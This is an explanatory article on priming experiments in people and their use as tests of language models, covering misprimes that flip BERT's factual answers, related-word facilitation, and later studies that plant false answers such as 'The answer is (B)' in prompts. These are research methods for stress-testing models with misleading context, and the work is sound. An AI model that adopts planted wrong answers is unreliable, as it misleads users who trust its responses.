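# Priming and misleading context as tests of language models

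## What is priming, and how can it be tried on a language model?

Priming is a change in the response to one item caused by an earlier item. Psychologists have studied it for more than fifty years, mostly with single words. For example, people recognize "doctor" a little sooner if they have just seen "nurse" than if they have just seen "bread". The earlier item is called the prime, and the later one, whose processing the experimenter measures, is called the target.

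Since about 2019, researchers have run versions of this experiment on language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn to predict words from very large amounts of text. They place a word or passage before a query and measure how the model's answer changes. Some want to know whether a model connects words by meaning roughly as people do. Others have a more practical worry, that a stray or false remark in the input will make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have got right.

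### The experiment on people

The usual task is lexical decision. A string of letters appears on a screen, and the participant presses one key if it is a word and another if it is a made-up string like "marb", as fast as possible without making mistakes. Participants don't need to know what a word means to do this, so it is surprising that meaning affects how fast they respond.

The founding experiment comes from Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*. They showed 12 high school students two strings at once, one above the other, and asked them to answer "yes" only if both were words. Forty-eight of the word pairs were common associates, such as bread–butter and nurse–doctor, taken from published norms of what people say in reply to a cue word. For the unassociated pairs they shuffled the second words, which gave bread–doctor and nurse–butter, so both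 conditions used the same words in different pairings. On average the students took 855 milliseconds to say yes to an associated pair and 940 to an unassociated one, and 11 of the 12 showed a gap of more than 30 milliseconds. They also made slightly fewer errors on the associated pairs, so they were not answering faster at the expense of accuracy. A second group of 12 judged whether the two strings were of the same kind, both words or both nonwords. That task was harder and slower, and the gap was 117 milliseconds.

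Later experimenters mostly show the prime before the target, which lets them control the time in between. They also distinguish several kinds of priming. In semantic priming, the kind described so far, the prime and target are related in meaning. In repetition priming, the prime is the target itself, and people process it faster the second time. Structural priming concerns grammar. Someone who has just heard "the girl gave the boy a book" is more likely to describe the next scene with the same construction.

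There are two standard explanations of semantic priming. The first is that memory is a network in which related concepts lie close together, and retrieving one spreads activation to its neighbours. After someone reads "nurse", "doctor" is therefore already partly active when it appears. This happens quickly and without intention. Meyer and Schvaneveldt also considered a rival idea, that memory works like a magnetic tape and needs longer to move between distant locations, but they could not decide between the two from their data. The second explanation is that a person who sees "nurse" guesses what is coming and prepares for it. Guessing takes time and attention, and a wrong guess should slow the response.

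In 1977 the psychologist James Neely separated the effects of deliberate expectation from those of long-standing association. He told participants that after the prime "body" the target would usually be part of a building, such as "door". Expectation now favoured "door", while association still favoured "heart". When the target followed about a quarter of a second after the prime, people responded faster to "heart", which they had no reason to expect, and no faster to "door". With a delay of around 700 milliseconds or longer, they were faster at "door" and slower at "heart" than after a neutral prime. Both processes therefore seem to be real, with association taking effect sooner than expectation. Psychologists call the effect facilitation when a prime speeds up processing of the target and interference when it slows processing down, as it did for "heart" at the longer delay. Researchers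 use the same two words when a prime makes a target more or less likely for a model.

Most model tests that need word pairs take them from *The semantic priming project* (Hutchison, Balota and colleagues, 2013), a collection assembled at four American universities. The project tested 768 people, 512 in lexical decision and 256 in reading the target aloud. Each of the 1,661 targets had two related primes. The target is people's most common reply to the first prime and a less common reply to the second. Each related prime also has an unrelated counterpart, which gives 3,322 triples of a target, a related prime and an unrelated prime.

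The prime stayed on the screen for 150 milliseconds, and the target appeared either 200 or 1,200 milliseconds after the prime's onset. Hutchison and colleagues chose these delays because researchers commonly treat priming below about 300 milliseconds as automatic and suspect deliberate strategy above it. In lexical decision at the short delay, people took 658 milliseconds to respond after the stronger kind of prime and 687 after an unrelated word, a gain of 29. The weaker kind gave a gain of 19. At the long delay, the gains were 21 and 15. Reading aloud produced much smaller gains, at most 9 milliseconds. One likely reason is that in lexical decision people can use a third process besides activation and expectation, which is to check the target against the prime. Nonwords are never related to the prime, so if people find a relation, they can tell that the target is a word.

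### Which priming findings are solid

Semantic priming between words replicates well. The best evidence is a 2025 study by Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*. They fixed their methods and analyses in advance and analysed lexical decisions from 25,163 people in 19 languages. They found the effect in every language, and it averaged about 31 milliseconds, with only small differences between languages.

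However, the average priming effect is far more reliable than the effects for individual words or people. Buchanan and colleagues split their data at random into halves and checked whether words that showed strong priming in one half also did so in the other. Reliability was 0.56 for words and 0.08 for individual people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. So if a model's strongest effects fall on different word pairs from the human ones, part of the mismatch may be noise in the human data.

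Social psychologists use the same word for a different body of research, which has replicated poorly. From the 1990s on, they reported that primes could change complex behaviour. In one well-known experiment, people walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling words related to old age, but a later team failed to reproduce this. In another, from 1998, students who had imagined life as a professor did 13 percent better on a trivia test than students who had imagined being a soccer hooligan. *Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) describes a large repeat of that experiment, using a protocol that one of the original researchers had helped to develop. Participants spent five minutes writing about one of the two roles and then answered 30 general-knowledge questions. Across the 23 laboratories that met every requirement, with 4,493 participants, the difference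 between the groups was 0.14 percent.

I would not take this failure as strong evidence against word priming, because the experiments were designed differently. A lexical decision experiment collects many responses from each person, each within moments of its prime, while the trivia experiment tested whether a single essay affected performance on a whole test. Language model researchers borrowed the word experiments.

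### From reaction times to probabilities

A language model has no useful reaction time, because it does about the same amount of computation for an expected word as for a surprising one. Researchers can instead measure the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

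A word's probability can change even when its logit does not. If an inserted word raises the logit of "talk" and leaves that of "fly" unchanged, the probability of "fly" still falls because "talk" takes a larger share of the total. Researchers therefore need to look at the logits to tell whether a prime weakened the right answer or only strengthened a competitor.

Many studies report surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability:

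surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and every further halving adds another bit. Surprisal is a reasonable stand-in for reaction time because it predicts some human measurements. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, point to earlier work in which the surprisal of a word under a language model predicted how long people spend reading it, and also the size of an electrical brain response linked to processing a word's meaning. They then define facilitation in a model by analogy with the human difference in response times:

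facilitation = surprisal(target after unrelated prime) − surprisal(target after related prime)

Their example is the sentence "I want to become a ___", with "pilot" as the target. The related version puts "airplane." before the sentence, and the unrelated version puts "table." there. If the model gives "pilot" a probability of 1 in 100 after "table" and 1 in 25 after "airplane", the probability has doubled twice, so the facilitation is 2 bits. A negative value would mean interference.

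A cloze question is a sentence with a blank to fill. Researchers can turn many factual questions into this form. For example, Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, turn "Who wrote 'Dubliners'?" into "___ wrote 'Dubliners'". The format suits BERT, the Google model used in many of the early tests, because BERT learned by filling in words hidden in ordinary text. It uses the words on both sides of a gap, so the blank can be anywhere. Most later models, including those behind chatbots, learned to predict the next token from the preceding ones alone. For them the blank has to come at the end, so the experimenter stops the text at, for example, "Birds can" and looks at which tokens the model ranks highest. When a developer releases only the model's answers and not the scores behind this ranking, researchers count how often the answers are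 right.

The text that researchers insert comes in several kinds. Here they are for one query, "Birds can ___", with "fly" as the correct answer.

| Kind of inserted text | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related | A word linked in meaning to the answer | Wings. Birds can ___ |
| Misleading (a misprime) | A wrong answer to the query | Talk? Birds can ___ |
| Irrelevant | A true statement on another subject | Munich is in Germany. Birds can ___ |
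| Random | A meaningless token or string | Xqv blorp. Birds can ___ |
| Counterfactual | A false statement | Cats can talk. Birds can ___ |

Any inserted text that does not help to answer the query is a distractor, and the word it promotes is the distracting token. In the second and last rows, that token is "talk". Kassner and Schütze coined the term misprime, and this example comes from their tests on BERT, which filled the blank with "talk". A misprime can also be a phrase within the sentence, as in their test "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ___", where BERT chose "Antioch" over the correct "Jerusalem".

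The choice of baseline also matters. Kassner and Schütze compared the primed query with the same query without a prime. Misra and colleagues objected that adding any word to the front of a sentence changes the input, whatever the word means, so they compared a related prime with an unrelated one, as psychologists do. Their method is better for measuring an effect of meaning. Comparing with an unprimed query shows whether the model still gives the right answer once the extra text is there, which matters more to a user.

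Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, notes that models can score well on standard benchmarks by exploiting accidental cues, for instance by calling two sentences contradictory whenever one contains a negation. Another advantage of materials from psychology is that psycholinguists write their sentences carefully to keep such cues out. But they write for human readers, and the items do not always work for language models. Misra and colleagues had to discard targets missing from BERT's vocabulary. They also needed natural sentences in which each remaining target had the right sense and varied in how predictable it was. They could use 2,112 of the 3,322 triples in the Semantic Priming Project.

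The two experiments differ most in whether the prime remains available. In the Semantic Priming Project, it disappeared after 150 milliseconds, so any influence it had on the target must have come from a trace in the participant's memory. Spreading activation and deliberate expectation are both theories about that trace. A model does not need such a trace, because the prime is still in its input when it makes the prediction, and it can use the prime as directly as any other word. Researchers can insert more text between prime and target, but this adds distance without making the prime fade over time, so Neely's manipulation of the delay has no exact counterpart. The 1971 experiment is closer to the model version than most of its successors are, because both words stayed on the screen until the student answered.

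The prime can also be relevant to a language model's task, whereas in lexical decision a participant could ignore it and still answer every item correctly. For a model trained to predict text, every earlier word is evidence about the later ones, and a passage that mentions an airplane is more likely to mention a pilot. A model that raises the probability of "pilot" after "airplane" may just be predicting well. When "Birds can ___" follows "Talk?", however, a fact about birds determines the answer, and a sensible reader would ignore the extra word.

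## What happens when a wrong answer is placed before a factual question?

Kassner and Schütze tested BERT-large, the bigger of the two original 2018 BERT models, on thousands of questions such as "Talk? Birds can ___". They took facts that the model could supply correctly, put a wrong answer in front of each question, and counted how many it still answered correctly. With the most misleading kind of word, it got about 60 percent of them wrong. They presented the work in July 2020 at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, and the result covers only this one model.

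### The questions and the misprimes

The questions come from LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a collection of facts that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. A knowledge base stores facts as triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and they tested how well a language model could do the same job. For most relations they wrote a sentence template, such as "X was born in Y", filled in the subject and left the object blank. They say a model knows a fact if it fills the blank correctly. Their main score is precision at 1, the share of questions for which the right word ranks first among about 21,000 candidates. Every answer has to be a single token, which rules out many names.

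LAMA has four sources. Google-RE covers where and when people were born and where they died. T-REx covers 41 relations from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, with up to 1,000 facts for each. Its relations fall into three groups. In a one-to-one relation, such as "capital of", each subject has its own answer. In a many-to-one relation (N-1), many subjects share an answer. For example, many cities are located in Germany. In a many-to-many relation (N-M), a subject can also have several right answers. ConceptNet supplies common sense, including the fact about birds, and SQuAD supplies 305 reading-comprehension questions in cloze form.

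Kassner and Schütze kept only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, since a misprime can't spoil an answer that is already wrong. This left 11,165 facts. They then put a word and a question mark at the front of each, in four versions. For "Munich is located in ___", where the answer is Germany, the versions look like this:

| Version | Text before the question | How they chose the word |
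|---|---|---|
| A | Dinosaurs? | At random |
| B | Somalia? | At random from the right answers to other questions about the same relation |
| C | Prussia? | From the wrong answers that BERT itself ranked high for this question |
| D | Prussia? This is great. What a surprise. Good to know. (and so on) | As in C, with 20 short neutral sentences after it |

In version C, the wrong answer had to be at least 30 percent less probable than the right one, so BERT gave the right answer a clearly higher probability before the wrong one was added. Kassner and Schütze also filtered out words that might have been correct. Version D uses 20 neutral sentences, such as "Nice seeing you.", which total at most 89 tokens, about the length of a paragraph.

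### How many answers BERT lost

The table gives the percentage of right answers that BERT lost in each version, with the largest groups of facts first.

| Source | Facts | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, many-to-one | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 2,774 | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| Google-RE, birthplace | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
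| ConceptNet | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| Google-RE, place of death | 88 | 14.8 | 47.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| SQuAD | 51 | 33.3 | – | 68.6 | 60.8 |
| Google-RE, date of birth | 25 | 72.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 88.0 |
| All, weighted by number of facts | 11,165 | 23 | 49 | 60 | 44 |

Kassner and Schütze did not calculate the last row. It treats each percentage as a share of the facts in its row and leaves SQuAD out of version B. The weighting matters because T-REx contributes 94 percent of the facts. Kassner and Schütze write that version C causes a drop of over 60 percent "in most cases". That is true of five of the eight sources, but those five contain only 696 facts in total. In the two largest groups, the loss was just under 60 percent. The most striking result in the table, the near-total collapse on birthplaces, is based on 386 questions.

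The type of word made the biggest difference. BERT lost 23 percent of its correct answers after a random word and 49 percent after a word of the right type. For a question about where a city is located, "Somalia" is the right type and "dinosaurs" is not. Choosing a wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly increased the loss by another 11 percentage points. This choice mattered more than word type for questions about birthplaces, where BERT lost 44.7 percent of its correct answers after another person's birthplace and almost all of them after a wrong city it already ranked highly.

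Distance between the wrong answer and the question weakened the effect more than the paper's wording suggests. Kassner and Schütze write that the drop persists with 20 sentences in between, and they say in their appendix that the full distance did not lessen it much. That holds for birthplaces, where the loss fell only from 99.5 to 98.4 percent. But the loss fell from 59.9 to 41.2 percent for many-to-one relations, the largest group, and from 60 to 44 percent over all facts. With fewer than 90 tokens of small talk in between, BERT recovered a net total of nearly 1,800 of the roughly 6,700 answers it had lost in version C.

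### What happened to the probabilities

Kassner and Schütze also list BERT's three most probable words for a few questions, with their log probabilities. For "Birds can ___", these were "fly" (−0.5), "sing" (−2.3) and "talk" (−2.8). With "Talk?" placed before the question, "talk" rose to −0.2 and "fly" fell to −2.5. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability of "talk" rose from 6 to 82 percent and that of "fly" fell from 61 to 8 percent. The surprisal of "talk" therefore fell by 3.8 bits (facilitation), and that of "fly" rose by 2.9 bits (interference).

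Most of the fall in "fly" follows from the rise in "talk". If the other words had kept their old proportions within the remaining 18 percent, "fly" would have been at about 12 percent. It was actually at 8 percent, so the misprime may also have weakened "fly" relative to the other words, but one example with rounded numbers isn't enough to tell.

Here are four more of their examples, converted in the same way.

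| Question | Misprime | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the misprime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___ | Kiev? | Moscow: 30% → 0.2% | 20% → nearly 100% |
| Isaac's chains are made out of ___ | Iron? | silver: 15% → under 7% | 11% → 67% |
| A beagle is a type of ___ | Pigeon? | dog: 90% → 27% | 2% → 25% |
| Quran is a ___ text | Secular? | religious: 37% → 22% | under 5% → 5% |

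The beagle question counts as unaffected by the misprime because "dog" still ranks first. Yet the misprime cut the probability of "dog" by more than two thirds and brought "pigeon" almost level with it. Precision at 1 depends only on the top-ranked answer, so it doesn't capture shifts like this one or distinguish a narrow lead from a wide one. BERT gave Moscow a probability of 30 percent and Kiev 20 percent, and its margin for "silver" over "iron" was even smaller, but LAMA counts both as known facts.

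Narrow leads of right answers over wrong ones may explain much of the variation between sources. BERT lost the smallest share of its correct answers where it had been right most often. About 70 percent of LAMA's one-to-one facts qualified for the test, and BERT lost 30 percent of them under version C. Of the many-to-one facts, 35 percent qualified, and BERT lost 60 percent of those. Only 13 percent of the birthplaces qualified, and BERT lost nearly all of them. In *KAMEL*, a later collection of facts, Kalo and Fichtel cite findings that models owe their good results on LAMA partly to educated guesses. For instance, a model can guess Moscow from a Russian name. Such guesses would be easy to overturn. The sources also differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

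Kassner and Schütze's other test, on negation, also supports the conclusion that BERT often relied on word associations and missed the sentence's meaning. They inserted "not" or a similar word into 42,867 LAMA questions. BERT-large ranked "fly" first for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", and in the many-to-one relations its first choice stayed the same for 45 percent of the questions. Later models can do much better. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on 100 two-choice questions from a set built partly from this material. The largest original GPT-3 scored 33 percent with a plain prompt, worse than guessing. A successor with further training, text-davinci-003, scored 98 percent when the prompt included worked examples of the reasoning.

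### Weak points in the design

Kassner and Schütze kept only questions that BERT had answered correctly, so its score without a misprime was 100 percent by construction. Their test could therefore detect inserted text turning right answers into wrong ones, but not wrong answers into right ones. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) found that context can both help and harm in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*. They gave BERT-large all the T-REx questions, each with a passage about a different subject that contained a plausible wrong answer. The passages made 3.7 percent of the answers worse and 3.3 percent better.

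Version A is the best protection against this problem, since it shows how much BERT loses when the added word is random. BERT still lost almost a quarter of its correct answers, so Kassner and Schütze, who call this version a sanity check, are too generous in concluding that a misprime does not confuse BERT merely by being there. A fairer estimate of what the choice of word contributes in version C is the difference between the losses in the two versions, about 37 points out of the 60.

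Version D has no such control. Kassner and Schütze did not report a run with the 20 neutral sentences alone, or with a random word in front of them. The 44 percent loss may therefore include harm from the neutral sentences themselves as well as what remains of the misprime's effect. If the neutral sentences do some harm, the misprime's effect faded by more than the drop from 60 to 44 percent.

The effect of misleading text also depends on how it is attached to the question. In the 2020 experiments by Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, BERT-large answered an average of 30.5 percent of LAMA questions correctly without added context. When they joined the misleading passage directly to the question, precision fell by 12.4 points, or about two fifths of the right answers. When they marked the passage and question as separate segments, which BERT's input format allows, it fell by only 0.5 points. They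 suggest that this difference comes from BERT's training, which included a second task of judging whether one stretch of text follows another. BERT classified only 10 to 14 percent of the misleading passages as belonging with the question, compared with around 90 percent or more of the passages found by a search system. RoBERTa, a similar model trained without this second task, was more vulnerable, and separating the texts helped it much less. Kassner and Schütze put the misprime at the beginning of the statement. Marking a boundary between the two might have prevented many of BERT's errors, though nobody seems to have tried this with single words.

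BERT also had to put some word in the blank, and Kassner and Schütze acknowledge that it could not admit ignorance. This matters most for questions like the one about Alexine, where BERT had only a weak preference before the misprime was added. Their table counts the right answers BERT lost, but doesn't separate cases where it repeated the misprime from other errors. In the examples they print, the new answer is usually the misprime, but they don't report how often this happened overall.

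Version C is close to a worst case for a single word, because for every question Kassner and Schütze chose a wrong answer that BERT itself already ranked highly. This is a good way to find a weakness, but it does not estimate how often a stray word in ordinary text would change an answer. Versions A and B probably give a better estimate of that.

Kassner and Schütze write that a person, unlike BERT, would ignore the misprime and answer "fly", but they tested no human participants. Their claim is plausible for birds but much less so for the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, where a reader who had never heard of him might well take "Kiev?" as a hint. The example in their title is also debatable, since parrots can talk. They suggest that BERT may match its input to similar sentences from training without having learned the facts, but the loss of correct answers after a misprime doesn't establish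 that by itself.

### Later models

Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the misprime test on a later model, though the data are easy to get. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face reposted them in April 2024 as *lama_primed_negated* (lintang, 2024), but without any results.

The closest thing to a replication is a short appendix by Zhang and colleagues. They put misprimes before their negated questions, as in "Apple? iPhone is not made by", where the negation makes "Apple" the wrong choice. Without misprimes, the larger original GPT-3 models already did worse on negated questions than the smaller ones, and misprimes made this decline with size steeper. This is some evidence that scale alone did not remove the weakness, at least up to the GPT-3 of 2020. But the questions were negated and offered two choices, so the misprime and the "not" could both have caused errors. Zhang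 and colleagues showed the result only as a graph, and left misprimes out of their published dataset because they thought misprimes were rare in real use.

More recent experiments plant a whole false claim instead of a single word. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, took 500 exam-style multiple-choice questions and inserted a sentence of the form "The answer is (B)", followed by the text of a wrong option. They counted how often the model gave that option, a figure missing from the BERT study. Without the inserted sentence, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 85.4 percent of the questions correctly; with it, the model gave the planted answer to 72.4 percent of them. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, the figures were 77.4 and 44.6 percent.

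These numbers can't be compared directly with BERT's, though they look worse, because the two tests differ too much. "The answer is (B)" is an explicit claim about the question, and a model trained to use the material it receives has some reason to accept it. Zhu and colleagues also told the models to reply with only the letter of an option. The results depended heavily on the label in front of the sentence. GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer 95.6 percent of the time with "Instruction:" but only 11.4 percent of the time with "Example:". The models almost never adopted a planted answer on arithmetic problems that they had to work out. So a wrong answer in the prompt can still mislead a strong model, especially when it is worded as something to rely on. It is unknown whether a bare "Talk?" would do the same.

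One worked example in *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the type of inserted text matters. Placing the single word "Calculator." before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 0.2, while a false statement naming Munich lowered it by 2.6. However, a full sentence about computers lowered it nearly as much as the false statement did.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) provides the best later evidence on distance. The researchers gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and checked whether each model answered Warsaw or London. The models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to recent ones with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Larger models tended to give the memorized capital more often (rank correlation 0.48).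 The researchers also measured what each model could recall without the false statement, to separate models that were misled from models that had never learned the fact. Several small models, for example, could not name any book's author even without a false statement in the prompt.

They then inserted unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question, much as Kassner and Schütze had inserted small talk. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the open research family Pythia, about 128 tokens of this text raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 percent. In other families the same filler often reduced false answers, by up to 28 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3 models and up to 39 in Mistral's Ministral-3. When the filler instead consisted of true statements about other countries' capitals, nearly all the Pythia models gave fewer false answers as it grew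 longer. BERT's partial recovery in version D therefore can't be used to predict how distance affects other models.

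## When does a related word help a prediction, and when does it hurt?

Kassner and Schütze chose their misprimes to cause errors, but in experiments on people, a related word usually helps. In 2020, Misra and colleagues tested whether a related word also helps BERT, for example whether "airplane" makes it better at predicting "pilot". They found that a related word placed before the sentence made the target more likely when the sentence gave few clues to the missing word, but often made it less likely when the sentence already pointed strongly to one word.

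### The experiment on BERT

Misra and colleagues used triples from the Semantic Priming Project, each made up of a target word, a related prime and an unrelated prime. For each target, they found sentences containing the word in two collections of short, simple stories, and hid the word. They then put either the related or the unrelated prime in front of the sentence and recorded the probability BERT gave the hidden word. In a second version, the prime came in a short sentence of its own, such as "The next word is airplane."

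Their measure of facilitation, surprisal after the unrelated prime minus surprisal after the related one, can also be written as a single logarithm:

facilitation = log₂ [P(target | related prime, sentence) / P(target | unrelated prime, sentence)]

They also needed a measure of contextual constraint, which is how strongly a sentence by itself determines the missing word. "He lost the ___ yesterday" leaves room for almost any object, while "She opened the door using a ___" leaves room for little besides a key. They gave each sentence to BERT-base and BERT-large without a prime, noted the probability of the word that each model ranked first, and averaged the two:

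constraint = ½ [max P_base(word | sentence) + max P_large(word | sentence)]

Psychologists use a similar method when they ask people to fill in a blank and count how many give the most common answer. Misra and colleagues also tried entropy, which takes the probabilities of all the words into account. Their two measures were strongly correlated (−0.89, negative because entropy is high when constraint is low).

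They sorted the sentences into ten bins, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and kept only triples with a sentence in every bin. They added an eleventh context, "the last word of this sentence is ___", which gives no clue to the word and has a constraint of 0.02. With 2,112 triples in 11 contexts each, they had 23,232 comparisons for each model and each form of the prime.

In both models, a related prime helped most in the neutral sentence, and helped less as the sentence more strongly constrained the next word. At almost every level of constraint, primes helped more in a sentence of their own than as single words. The kind of relation mattered mainly when the sentence gave few clues to the next word. In the neutral sentence, synonyms (anger and fury), antonyms (deep and shallow) and members of the same category (bed and sofa) helped clearly more than the other common relations.

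Part of the decline is arithmetic, because a word's probability can't exceed 1. A word that already has a probability of 0.8 can gain at most 0.32 bits, while a word at 0.02 can gain up to 5.6 bits. Losses have no such limit. The limit on gains helps explain why facilitation shrinks towards zero in sentences that favour the target, but not why it would turn negative.

Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, found a similar ranking of relations without asking a model to predict anything. They compared the lists of numbers an OpenAI model uses to represent the two words in each pair. Antonyms, synonyms and members of the same category again ranked near the top, and pairs that form a phrase, such as "mountain" and "top", ranked near the bottom.

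They avoided putting a prime in front of a text because even punctuation changes the result. In their example, GPT-3 gave "race" a probability about 40 times higher in "car-race" than in "car race". This objection to the BERT experiment is weaker than it looks, because the related and unrelated primes there had the same full stop after them. Li raises the more serious objection that a lone word followed by an unconnected sentence rarely appears in natural text, so BERT's reaction to such input may be a poor guide to how it uses words in ordinary passages.

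### When the related word does harm

Positive facilitation shows only that the target was more likely after the related prime than after the unrelated one. Both primes could have made the target less likely than it was with no prime. Misra and colleagues therefore added a stricter criterion, which counts a case as priming only if the target is also more likely after the related prime than with no prime. With single-word primes, BERT-base met this criterion in at most 49 percent of cases in each constraint bin from the eighth (0.7–0.8) upwards.

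The fall below 50 percent does not show that related words distract BERT more often than they help it, as the paper concludes. A case passes only if the version with the related word gives a higher probability than both the version with an unrelated word and the unprimed sentence. If primes only shifted the probabilities at random, this would happen about a third of the time. A case can also fail because the unrelated word happened to help. The declining share is good evidence that related words help less in constraining sentences, but counting how often they do harm would require comparing the related version directly with the unprimed sentence.

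They do print two clear examples of harm, both from BERT-large.

| Sentence | Target | After the unrelated prime | After the related prime | Facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana was a young artist who spent many hours a day ___. | painting | 0.79 ("champagne") | 0.10 ("drawing") | about −3.0 bits |
| She cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast. | bacon | 0.78 ("meteorite") | below 0.03 ("pork") | below −4.7 bits |

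The surprisal of "painting" is −log₂ 0.79 = 0.34 bits after "champagne" and −log₂ 0.10 = 3.32 bits after "drawing", a difference of 0.34 − 3.32 ≈ −3.0 bits. The second calculation, for "bacon", gives only a limit because the word dropped out of BERT's five most likely words after "pork". The fifth of those had a probability of 0.03, so the probability of "bacon" was at most 0.03.

The two cases differ in kind. "Drawing" fits the blank as well as "painting" does, and BERT repeated it, as happens with a misprime. The probability of "drawing" rose from 0.06 to 0.88, which accounts for the whole drop in "painting". If every other word had kept its old proportion within the remaining 12 percent, "painting" would have ended up at 0.10, and it did. The prime seems to have strengthened "drawing" without weakening "painting" relative to the other words.

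"Pork" was not among BERT's top five predictions. The most likely word became "eggs", at 0.20, followed by "potatoes", "tea", "pancakes" and "cheese" at 0.03 or 0.04 each. If only "eggs" had gained, "bacon" would still have been at about 0.63, so the prime must have raised a large part of the vocabulary relative to "bacon". Misra and colleagues write that BERT demoted "bacon" in favour of other foods related to pork, but none of the five is a meat, and "sausage", which came second when the prime was "meteorite", had also dropped out. Perhaps BERT treated the meat as already mentioned and favoured foods that go with it. One example can't settle this, and the paper doesn't report how common each kind of distraction is.

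Neither prediction is factually wrong, since an artist may well spend hours a day drawing. "Distraction" here means only that BERT became less likely to predict the word in the original story.

A related word can become more probable even where it makes no sense. Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, gave eight models, including BERT, GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, sentences such as "Meg will go to the park to walk her ___". The expected word is "dog", and both "tail" and "tyre" are absurd, but all eight models assigned higher probability to words like "tail", which are related to the expected word, than to words like "tyre". In a second set of sentences ("The commuter drove to work in her ___", with "brakes" against "poetry"), this held for every model except BERT. So even a strongly constraining sentence raises the probability of both the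 likely word and, to a smaller extent, words related to it, which gives a related prime more than one candidate to promote.

### A test on GPT-4o mini

Misra and colleagues tested only BERT and suggested that models that process text from left to right might behave differently. *Semantic Priming in GPT* (Colombi and Strapparava, 2025) is the nearest thing to a repeat of their study on a chatbot model. Colombi and Strapparava took 250 triples from the Semantic Priming Project and wrote a sentence for each target. For the target "above", the sentence was "The Ferrari finished six places … the Mercedes", preceded by either "below" or "postage". They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to fill each gap with one word, once after each prime, for a total of 500 requests.

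OpenAI's interface does not reveal the whole probability distribution, so Colombi and Strapparava asked for the 15 most likely alternatives at each step. In 40 percent of the requests, they could not find the target or piece it together from fragments, and so had no value for it. Only 127 of the 250 pairs had a value after both primes, and in those the target was significantly more likely after the related word. When they filled in the missing values with statistical estimates, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.088). They conclude that priming in the model is fragile.

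They report no effect sizes, but their test statistic allows a rough estimate. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the pairs by the size of the difference and adds up the ranks separately for each direction of difference. For 127 pairs, the ranks total 8,128. If the reported 1,793 is the smaller of the two sums, as is usual, the other sum is 78 percent of the total, which is a fairly large effect. The result for the filled-in data is inconsistent. The ranks of 250 pairs total 31,375, so the reported sum of 441 would put almost 99 percent of the total in one direction. With a sum of 441, a p-value of 0.088 would fit a test on about 50 pairs.

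The missing values are also informative, because a target is mostly missing when the model gives it a low probability. In about 44 pairs, the target appeared after only one of the two primes. If that prime was usually the related one, these pairs are some of the strongest cases of priming in the data, and the analysis of complete pairs leaves them out. The study gives reasonable evidence that GPT-4o mini shows semantic priming. It can't show whether the effect shrinks as sentences become more predictable, because Colombi and Strapparava did not measure predictability.

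### Semantic leakage

Related words also influence open-ended text, which is most of what chatbots write and has no single target word. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave GPT-4o the text "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". In another example, a man who likes koalas has eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. Gonen and colleagues call this semantic leakage and mention semantic priming as a closely related phenomenon in people.

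The study measured this leakage with 109 prompts of this kind, each paired with a control, such as "His favorite food is", that left out the irrelevant remark. An automatic similarity measure was used to determine which of the two continuations was closer in meaning to the extra word. The Leak-Rate is the percentage of cases in which the continuation of the prompt with the remark is closer, with ties counting as half, so a model without leakage should score 50. All 13 models scored above 50. GPT-4o scored between 70 and 85, depending on the similarity measure, and 72 when two people who did not know the purpose of the study judged the continuations.

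A rate of 72 percent means that the judges found the continuation with the remark closer 44 percentage points more often than the control, not that 72 percent of answers leaked. The rate also doesn't measure how much closer the continuation was. Smilga (2025) points out in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* that the rate counts sensible repetition as a leak, such as when a house was painted green and the story later mentions "a green house".

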